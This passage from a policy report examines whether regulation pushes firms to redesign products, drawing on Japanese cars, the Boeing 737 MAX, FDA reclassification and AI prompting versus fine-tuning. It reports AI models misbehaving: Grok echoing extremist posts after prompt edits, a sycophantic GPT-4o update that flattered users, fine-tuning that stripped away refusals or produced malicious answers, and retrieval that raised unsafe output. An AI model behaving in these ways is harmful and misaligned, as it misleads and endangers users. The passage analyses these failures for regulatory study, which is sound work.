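1. They grouped car models by weight, in intervals of 10 kg.
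2. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of models in each interval, leaving out the intervals where a step began.
3. They used the curve to estimate how many models would have been at each step without the incentive.
4. They adjusted the curve to keep the total number of models the same, because the extra models at a step must have come from somewhere else. They assumed that these had been lighter, by no more than one step.

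The curve implies about 104 models at 1,520 kg, but there were about 389. Ito and Sallee estimated that the models that moved to this weight gained about 115 kg. At 2,020 kg, there were more than eight times as many models as the curve implies.

When the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters moved with them. That shift makes it unlikely that the clusters had a cause unrelated to the rules, such as a popular engine that happens to produce cars of a certain weight. The government also introduced a tax incentive with the same steps, so the bunching after 2009 may be a response to either policy. Before 2009, only the fuel-economy standard could have caused the bunching.

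Ito and Sallee estimated that the policy led manufacturers to make about 10% of car models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. They counted each model once, regardless of how many cars it sold. They also assumed that no car moved more than one step, so the true increase could be larger.

The extra weight makes cars more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee used other researchers' estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises a car's lifetime probability of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points. At that rate, an extra 110 kg (242 pounds) raises the probability by about 0.022 percentage points. If 10% of the 5 million cars sold in Japan each year were that much heavier, there would be about 109 additional deaths over the lifetimes of one year's cars. Valuing each life at $9.3 million, they put the loss at about $1 billion a year. They call this a back-of-the-envelope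 estimate, and it assumes that the affected models sell as well as the others.

This is strong evidence that companies redesign products because of a regulatory cutoff (premise 3). It also meets premise 1, because a small difference in weight changed the legal requirement. But the carmakers were avoiding a stricter standard rather than a review, and a fuel-economy test would not have caught the danger to other road users. Of the harms, only the extra fuel use fits premise 4, since a lighter car would have had to meet a tougher target.

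Companies do not bunch at every cutoff. Ito and Sallee cite research that found livestock farms shrank to stay below a federal regulatory size limit. They also cite a study of a Clean Air Act exemption for small firms, which found that companies moved to less regulated counties but did not appear to stay small to qualify.

A similar test for AI would be difficult even if companies disclosed how much compute they used for training, because frontier AI models are far fewer than the 1,000 or more car models on sale in Japan every year. If a curve predicted four models just below a compute threshold and researchers found eight, they could not rule out chance, which would produce eight or more about 5% of the time.

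Bunching is also of little use for studying the choice between prompting and fine-tuning, because that choice has no scale on which a product could sit just below a limit. Researchers would instead need comparisons over time and between countries, like those suggested earlier.

### Pilot training and the Boeing 737 MAX

The investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX show what people said when making decisions, which the plant and car data do not. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drawing on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US.

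When a manufacturer updates an aircraft, the FAA decides how much training pilots of the older version need before they can fly the new one. It uses five levels of training. At Level A, pilots might only read a bulletin. Level B can consist of lectures or a computer course, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft.

Boeing wanted the MAX to require Level B pilot training or less. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, told the committee's staff that this "was a design objective". Simulator training would have been expensive for airlines and slow to arrange. In January 2020, Southwest Airlines had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators. Giving each pair of pilots one two-hour session would take about five and a half months, even if each simulator ran for 20 hours a day. In July 2014, two years before the FAA reached even a provisional decision, Boeing announced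 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course.

Boeing had an aerodynamic reason for adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres this pushed the nose up and made the controls feel less smooth than FAA rules required. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

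Boeing chose how to describe the software partly to avoid training and extra certification work. At a meeting in 2013, employees discussed the risk that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". An entry in Boeing's compliance database included the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The employees planned to call the software MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised by the FAA to do certification work on its behalf approved the plan.

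Boeing disputes that it hid anything. In a letter to the committee, its lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had said that it was new. The committee's staff agree that the FAA received some information of this kind, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. Their objection is to what regulators and pilots did not learn:

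- **A slow reaction in testing.** In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.
- **A more powerful version.** Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at lower speeds.
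- **The pilots' manual.** About three hours after Boeing's managers approved that redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot who made the request knew about it either.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

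The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation experts that examined the certification, concluded that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to FAA groups that did not communicate well. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the software, they would probably have required a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser. The panel thought this paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

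The Boeing records are unusually good evidence about motive (premise 3), because employees wrote that they wanted to avoid certification and training costs. The records also show that the company considered those costs large (premise 2). The panel identified a particular danger that a closer review would probably have found, which supports premise 4. However, investigators who know how an accident happened can easily overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

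The case is a weaker example of substitution. Calling MCAS an addition to Speed Trim changed its label but not its design, much as bank staff might call a model a calculator. Some evidence suggests that training costs also influenced design decisions. In 2014, for instance, a senior employee warned that some new cockpit alerts could endanger Level B training and have "very severe consequences" for the programme. But the report does not show that Boeing would have built MCAS differently if training had been free. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. Boeing may have dropped these safeguards from the MAX for reasons unrelated to training.

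Investigators studied the 737 MAX case because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often manufacturers downplay a change without causing an accident. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and supported simulator training (Fox Business, *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*).

An AI developer could likewise describe a new capability as an extension of an old feature. Boeing's 2016 redesign is an even closer parallel, because Boeing made its software more powerful after regulators had formed a view of it. Boeing's managers had to formally approve that change, which left a dated record, but a developer who edits a prompt to widen what an AI agent may do may leave no such record. However, most AI products have no equivalent of the FAA, so their developers have less to gain from describing new capabilities as extensions of old ones.

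### Medical devices moved to lighter review

If heavy review pushes companies away from certain products, lighter review should bring them back. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) tested this by studying medical device types that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class. Class III devices generally need premarket approval supported by clinical evidence. Class II devices usually need the 510(k) clearance described earlier, and most Class I manufacturers only have to register.

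Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including some soft contact lenses, and a larger group that it had moved from Class II to Class I. For each type, Rogers compared the change in outcomes with the change for device types that stayed in the same class over the period. If patents for a reclassified device rose from 8 a year to 20 while patents for a comparable device rose from 8 to 10, the estimated effect would be 10 patents a year. Rogers repeated the analysis with three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices that treated similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later.

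| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600% in FDA submissions, from 0.1 a year | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

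The 600% increase is from a small base, about one new company every ten years, to seven in the same period. The least experienced companies increased their submissions the most, by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. This supports premise 2, that review is expensive enough to affect decisions, especially for companies that have not learned how to deal with the FDA. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put their average FDA-related costs at $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval. Those figures are for new devices, and updating an existing product would usually cost much less.

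Submissions to the FDA jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually. One of Rogers's explanations is that companies had been holding back products because approval cost too much. Like the plant owners, these companies had postponed a change instead of redesigning their products.

Rogers also found no effect on similar device types that kept their old classification. If companies had been designing products to fit a neighbouring type with easier review, some should have switched back after the reclassification, reducing activity in the neighbouring type. This is evidence against widespread substitution between device types, though it doesn't show whether companies redesign products within a type. Rogers attributes the result to specialisation, since practising doctors invent many devices for their own field. AI developers are less tied to one approach, because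 a team that can fine-tune a language model can usually prompt one too.

The safety results challenge premise 4. Moving devices to lighter review did not clearly increase serious harm, and moving them from Class II to Class I appears to have reduced it. Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. In the 1990s, a company that had met FDA's requirements for a Class II device could often cite its compliance as a defence when patients sued. In Class I it lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Two further results fit this account. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. It did not detectably improve after a 2015 reclassification of devices whose makers had already lost the defence.

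Whether this would hold for AI depends partly on who chooses the products that get lighter review. The FDA chose established devices with relatively good safety records. When a developer picks a design to avoid review, nobody has checked that the design is safe enough to skip it. Developers who expect to fail a review also have the most to gain from avoiding it.

Rogers also found that lighter review had better effects on safety for device types that had been in use longer. The estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These thresholds are rough, especially the first, which comes from a small number of device types. After decades of use, companies and regulators have usually learned how a device fails. Clinical tools based on large language models are only a few years old, and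 some of what their developers learn about failures may stop being true when the vendor replaces the model.

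## How much behaviour can change without retraining

When a clinic prompts a vendor's model, the clinic can edit the prompt or replace a guideline, and the vendor can release a new model, all without the clinic training anything. The premise that avoiding review leaves real risks in place (premise 4) holds only if such changes can have more than minor effects. Failures at xAI and OpenAI in 2025 suggest that the effects can be severe. But fine-tuning, the design that the clinic would be giving up, can also make a model behave badly, so premise 4 also depends on how the risks of these changes compare with those of fine-tuning.

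### The Grok prompt incidents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Some of Grok's behaviour comes from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. Changes to those instructions went wrong three times in 2025.

In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump were spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide'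 Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's admission that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In the worst failure, a software update accidentally added eleven old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI switched the bot off 16 hours after the update.

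The web page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full explanation, in which the company wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using its models had been affected. Its engineers tried removing instructions and traced the behaviour to three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts when it should have refused.

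This account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. A model with stronger safety training might have refused whatever the prompt said. Still, if other services using xAI's models really were unaffected, the added instructions must have caused much of the behaviour.

A review would probably have caught the July problem. xAI confirmed the repair by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the problem, and it could have run a similar simulation before the update. The February and May incidents are weaker evidence for premise 4, because employees bypassed the approval process. A stricter review would not have helped unless xAI's software had also blocked unapproved edits. None of the three incidents is an example of substitution, since xAI trains its own models and there is no sign that it relied on prompts to avoid review.

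### How much ordinary rewording matters

Most prompt edits are less dramatic, and researchers have studied them by asking a model the same questions with differently worded instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings of accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning but different formats. For Meta's Llama-2-70B, the gap between the best and worst prompts was about 45 points. These are worst cases, and Llama-2 dates from 2023.

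Part of the problem was the scoring, because some tests mark a correct answer wrong if it isn't phrased in one exact form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to about half a percentage point. Human graders largely agreed with that model's judgements.

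But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. The human graders marked answers to 300 questions from six tests. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. Two versions of a message-sorting prompt could therefore have the same accuracy but miss heart attacks in different messages.

Developers learn little about how a model will respond to an edited prompt by repeating a test with the original one. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick the 20 most important genes from a set of experimental results. Some models gave very stable answers to one prompt, then chose a substantially different list when the researchers changed a few words.

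Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied refusals. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt, such as prompts that emphasised answering directly or refusing harmful requests. From the results they calculated two quantities:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at refusing unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. A lower c means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

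Prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 when the prompt emphasised answering and 0.302 when it emphasised refusing, and it fell in every one of the 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.37, a model would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones when the prompt emphasised answering, and 81% and 7% when it emphasised refusing. Emphasising refusal prevents more harm but turns away more people with legitimate questions. A clinic could face the same trade-off if it told its tool to mark any unclear message as urgent.

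The choice of model affected d′ far more than the type of prompt did, with effect sizes of 0.91 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison between models is rough, because three of the most advanced ones received only 28 to 30 requests each, while the others received 850. It also relies on a small language model's classifications of the responses, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample. But the result fits the Medicaid study, in which rival models given the same prompt performed very differently.

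### Adding and replacing documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study of 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions, tested whether retrieval makes models safer by letting them base their answers on trusted documents. For each question, a search program found five paragraphs from Wikipedia and gave them to the model. A second language model then judged whether the response was unsafe.

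Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions without it and 9.2% with it. Harmful text was rarely the cause, as 94.7% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs contained none. The table shows how often five of the models gave unsafe responses.

| Model | No retrieval | Safe paragraphs | At least one unsafe paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
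| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |

Models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways. One turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their own training, even though the researchers told them to use only the paragraphs provided. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse a harmful question asked on its own but does not prepare them for a request to summarise sources. Gemma's good result was misleading because it was poor at using documents and refused 22% of harmless questions.

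The experiment changed the instructions as well as adding documents, so the documents may not explain the whole increase. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated some of the possible causes by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random documents.

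In tests by An and colleagues, all five models gave the most unsafe responses when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer, three models were about as safe as they were without retrieval, or safer. Microsoft's Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 was clearly less safe. Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When it had related documents, its response stated that they lacked the information but then explained what to do anyway. Random documents made every model safer, so longer input alone doesn't explain the increase in unsafe responses.

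Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 4.3% of the harmful questions when the documents it was given were only on the same topic, and 41.3% when one of them contained the answer. Changing the documents produced this difference without any change to the model or the software. Someone who adds a batch of files to a company's document store could do the same without knowing it.

Both studies measured whether models refuse dangerous requests, which a message-sorting tool will rarely receive. The Medicaid study is more relevant to the clinic. In that study, retrieval led Claude to catch fewer hazards and raise fewer false alarms.

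### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes in this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reinforcement learning rewards. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

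Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead.

This is awkward evidence for premise 4. OpenAI could test far more thoroughly than a clinic could, and its reviewers still missed the fault. An outside reviewer who relied on the same test scores would probably have missed it too. Reviewers who gave more weight to the testers' unease might have stopped the release. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when other results look good.

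OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes gave little detail about what had changed. Users therefore had no particular reason to look for a problem.

### Fixed model versions

A product built on a vendor's model can change in the same way. The clinic's software identifies the model by name when it sends a message. If that name refers to whatever version is current, the vendor can switch models while the clinic's own code, prompt and records stay the same. The clinic may find out only when nurses notice that the tool is missing messages it used to catch.

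Using a fixed, dated version of the model prevents this kind of change. The clinic can test that version and know that it will have the same parameters next week. This is the best protection available to a small team, but it covers only the model. It would not have prevented a failure like Grok's in July, which came from instructions added around the model. It also doesn't protect against changes to documents or an employee editing the clinic's prompt.

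A product can behave differently without being modified if people write to it differently. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions of patients to change the patient's gender or the tone, for example by making the text more emotional. In cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after the rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5's fell by 13, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. A clinic's tool could therefore become less accurate if the clinic began serving more anxious patients, with no change to the product that would trigger a review.

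Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) note in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that a language model's answers can vary between runs even when developers turn off the setting that adds randomness.

Fixed versions eventually expire, as GPT-4o will in January 2027. A clinic that has kept one version for two years then has to accept two years of changes at once, with only a few months to test them. A clinic that updates more often may face smaller changes each time and gets repairs sooner, but it has to pay for more tests.

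### How fine-tuning can go wrong

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ten harmful examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many requests it had refused. More worryingly for an ordinary developer, training on harmless instructions also weakened the model's refusals, though by less.

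Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o did not do this. A developer who tested only the model's code would have missed the change. The experiment shows only what can happen, since few companies would deliberately train on such data.

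An and colleagues also found that, without retrieval, Mistral V0.2 gave unsafe responses to 8.7% of the harmful questions and Mistral's next version, V0.3, gave them to 20.5%, so an upgrade that looked routine more than doubled the rate. Zephyr, a version of Mistral that its developers had fine-tuned with alignment removed, gave them to 38.5%. These models differ in several ways, and the study was not designed to compare them.

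Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, and can do so more effectively than a prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) compared the two on the same base model, using harmful requests disguised by methods such as persuasive arguments or ciphers. On average, the model complied with 25.4% of the requests by default, 19.0% with a safety prompt and 0.0% after fine-tuning on better refusals. This is close to a fair comparison of how strongly each method can change behaviour, but because both were meant to improve safety, it doesn't show which more often makes a product worse by accident.

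Fine-tuning may also make a product less sensitive to later prompt edits. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, reduced sensitivity to small changes in wording, and that larger models were also less sensitive. A clinic that replaced a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one would therefore lose the benefit of fine-tuning but gain the benefit of size.

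### Comparing the four kinds of change

| Change | Size of effect | Reversing it | Who can see it | Testing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Usually modest on average, occasionally severe | Minutes, if someone saved the old text | The developer can read every word | Quick to run and easy to skip |
| Retrieval change | Depends on the model and on what the documents contain | Quick, once someone finds the document responsible | The documents are readable, but their effect is not | Hard, because it depends on each question and the documents found for it |
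| Vendor update | Potentially large, across every task | Possible only while the old version is available | The customer sees a version name and the vendor's notes | The vendor tests broadly, but the customer has to test its own task |
| Fine-tuning | Potentially large, for better or worse | Quick, if the earlier model is still available | The training examples are readable, but the parameters are not | Easy for the intended task, hard for side effects |

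Prompts are the easiest of the four to repair. When OpenAI saw that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt the same night, which it said reduced much of the harm. Restoring the old model took about 24 hours. xAI could delete the faulty instructions from Grok once it had found them. Developers can't delete a single unwanted behaviour from a fine-tuned model in this way, so they have to go back to an earlier version or train again.

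A prompt's effects can be hard to predict from its text. xAI needed experiments to find out that telling its chatbot to match the tone of a post had led it to praise Hitler. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts collected from the internet, recommends keeping every version of a prompt, repeating a standard set of tests after each edit, and checking for instructions that contradict each other.

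Outsiders usually see much less than the developer does. In July 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind published the system prompts of its most advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Published prompts can also be incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the July incident did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. *Configuration, Not Conscience* found that prompts leaked by users for five Anthropic models were five to eight times as long as the official versions.

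Testing takes about the same amount of work whichever kind of change the developer makes. Suppose a change causes the clinic's tool to miss one in 50 of the urgent messages it used to catch. If the clinic tests it on 30 such messages, there is a 55% chance that no new mistake will appear (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). With 200 messages, the chance falls to about 2%. These odds are the same whether the clinic edited a prompt or fine-tuned the model. But a fine-tuning project usually has labelled examples from the start, while someone can write a prompt without collecting any.

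A vendor can afford much larger tests than this, and a clinic that prompts a well-tested model benefits from them. Fine-tuning may reduce that benefit by weakening the safety training that the vendor tested. But according to OpenAI's account of its release process, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, so they may be of little use for judging how well a model sorts patients' messages.

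### Where the premise holds

The premise is most convincing for public chatbots whose instructions employees can change at any time. In July, Grok's behaviour changed drastically overnight without any training, and a test of the finished product would probably have caught the change. The premise is also plausible for tools that answer open-ended questions from a large collection of unchecked documents. Testing the model alone is not enough for these tools. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when given documents that contained the answer or covered the same topic.

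The Medicaid study provides good evidence of how changing the model affects the behaviour of a clinical tool such as the message sorter, but evidence on changing the prompt's wording is limited. Ong and colleagues list the effect of new model versions among the things regulators do not yet understand. Routine prompt edits seem to change average accuracy much less than changing the model does, but a few changed answers could matter a great deal if they concern heart attacks. An edit meant to restrict what a tool does may also fail, as it did when researchers told models not to give device-like medical advice.

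The premise is weak for a narrow tool whose developer uses a fixed model version, repeats a good test after every edit and has a person read each case. Prompting might even make such a tool safer than fine-tuning would, because it leaves the vendor's safety training intact and lets the developer undo a mistake in minutes. Reviewers may also overlook the risks of fine-tuning. Ong and colleagues warn that regulators could treat fine-tuning or added retrieval as a low-risk "design iteration" of the same underlying model, even though both can change its risks significantly.

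No published experiment appears to have compared all four kinds of change on one product using the same tests. The closest comparisons each cover part of the question. Shifa and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning for accuracy, *PsychoSafe* compared them for refusals, and the Medicaid study compared models and retrieval but not fine-tuning.

Even a complete experiment would measure only how much each change can harm a product. Premise 4 also depends on how much of that harm a review would prevent. OpenAI's reviewers missed a serious fault in a model they had tested extensively. To measure how often reviewers miss faults, researchers could give them products with known faults, some introduced by prompts and some by fine-tuning, and count how many the reviewers find.

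## Tying review to changed behaviour instead of changed design

One remedy for substitution is to apply the same review to all products that do the same job with the same risk, whatever their design. The developer of a message-sorting tool would then save nothing on reviews by prompting a model instead of fine-tuning one.

### The case for equal treatment

The principle rests on four claims:

1. A regulator can tell when two products do the same job with the same risk.
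2. Tests can detect the changes in behaviour that matter.
3. Once a regulator has the test results, the design adds no useful information about risk.
4. Companies will test thoroughly even when a bad result brings more regulation.

A message-sorting tool has one job, so a regulator could write a test for it. The intended purpose and risk level of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be hard to determine, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out. A company can also move a system from a low-risk use to a high-risk one without altering it, and a test for changed behaviour would not detect this.

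Knowing a model's design can also help a reviewer decide what to test. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, so a reviewer who knows about any fine-tuning has a reason to test the model more widely.

The claim about thorough testing is the most doubtful for frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law applying only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to run the same tests, but would then need some other way to decide who counts as a developer.

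Whether a test can detect the changes that matter depends on its size and what it measures. China's rule for medical devices shows how much these details affect the result.

### China's rule for retrained devices

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) divides changes to AI devices into two kinds, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026). An algorithm-driven change alters the algorithm and normally counts as major, so the manufacturer has to submit it for review. A data-driven change comes from adding training data and counts as major only if the device's performance shows a statistically significant difference from its performance at the last registration. The manufacturer handles minor changes through its own quality system.

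The regulator set out the test in 2019 in *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, its since-replaced review points for deep-learning software that supports medical decisions. Manufacturers had to evaluate the performance of every retrained version, including those that turned out to need no submission, so they could not avoid review by declining to test. Each version was compared with the registered one, so they also could not avoid review by splitting a large decline into a series of small ones.

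Suppose a manufacturer registered software that reads 90% of chest scans correctly. The manufacturer then adds new scans to the training data, and the retrained version scores 87%. If each version is tested on its own set of n scans, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13)/n]. A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

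With 200 scans for each version, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The three-point drop is 0.94 standard errors, so the change counts as minor. With 1,000 scans, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the same drop counts as major. The classification changes at about 870 scans.

| Scans per version | Drop in standard errors | Classification | Plausible change in accuracy (95% range) |
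|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.94 | Minor | −9.2 to +3.2 points |
| 500 | 1.49 | Minor | −7.0 to +1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.11 | Major | −5.8 to −0.2 points |

A manufacturer that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason to run a small test. The 2019 text set no minimum number of scans for this comparison and named no statistical method, though the method can also affect whether a change counts as major. Suppose the manufacturer runs both versions on the same 500 scans. The new version gets 20 scans wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has again fallen by three points, but the difference is now (20 − 5)/√(20 + 5) = 3 standard errors, so the change is major.

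Very large tests cause the opposite problem. With 50,000 scans for each version, an improvement from 90% to 90.5% is statistically significant. The 2019 text counted good effects as well as bad ones, so the manufacturer with the most thorough test could face a review for a tiny improvement.

A better rule would make the manufacturer show that the new version is not much worse. If the limit were a drop of five points, all three tests in the table would lead to a review, because none of them rules out a larger drop. Small tests would count against the manufacturer. Even a new version that scored 90% again would fail with 200 scans, where the margin of error is 5.9 points, but would pass with 1,000. The plan that FDA authorised for Fibresolve set a limit of this kind at ten points.

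Average accuracy can also hide the most important errors. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. The old version detects 45 of them and the new one 40, so missed cases double from five to ten. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and the drop in detection is not statistically significant even when the 50 patients are analysed separately (1.4 standard errors). Amstat News' *AI–Enabled Medical Devices and Diagnostics* lists rare diseases and the difficulty of establishing the true diagnosis among the main obstacles to evaluating these devices.

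### Where China's rule still depends on design

China's rule ties review to changed behaviour only when the change comes from adding data. A manufacturer that has found a better algorithm has a reason to keep the old one and train it on more scans, because the new algorithm would normally need a review even if its scores were identical. The 2019 text also classed retraining without the original data as an algorithm change. A manufacturer that discarded scans from obsolete machines before retraining would therefore need a review, while one that kept them and added newer scans might not.

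The 2019 list of algorithm changes did not include prompts or retrieved documents. Changes to either would have come under the general test, which made any update major if it affected safety or effectiveness. As with FDA's rule, the manufacturer would have had to notice that editing a prompt might have such an effect.

Liu and Yu write that some developers would intentionally limit features that could trigger costly requirements. This directly describes the substitution effect, and they may have seen it happen, since their affiliations include a research institute of the device maker United Imaging. But they name no product or company, and leaving out a feature counts as substitution only if another design does the same job.

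### Measuring behaviour in general-purpose models

The EU has considered a behavioural test for deciding when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two approaches. A regulator could measure the change directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. It could also rely on indirect signs, such as how much compute and data the modifier used for fine-tuning.

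Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in average accuracy. Suppose two versions each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong but have only 20 of those errors in common. Their accuracy is identical, yet 160 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of those changes may be noise, so the regulator would first have to measure how often the original model's answers change when it is given the same questions again.

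This work was one of a series of studies that informed the European Commission's guidelines, according to AI Watch (2025), a Commission website. The Commission nevertheless chose a compute test, the one-third rule, as its main criterion. A company can apply this test before it spends any money on a modification.

### The wider definitions in SB 1047

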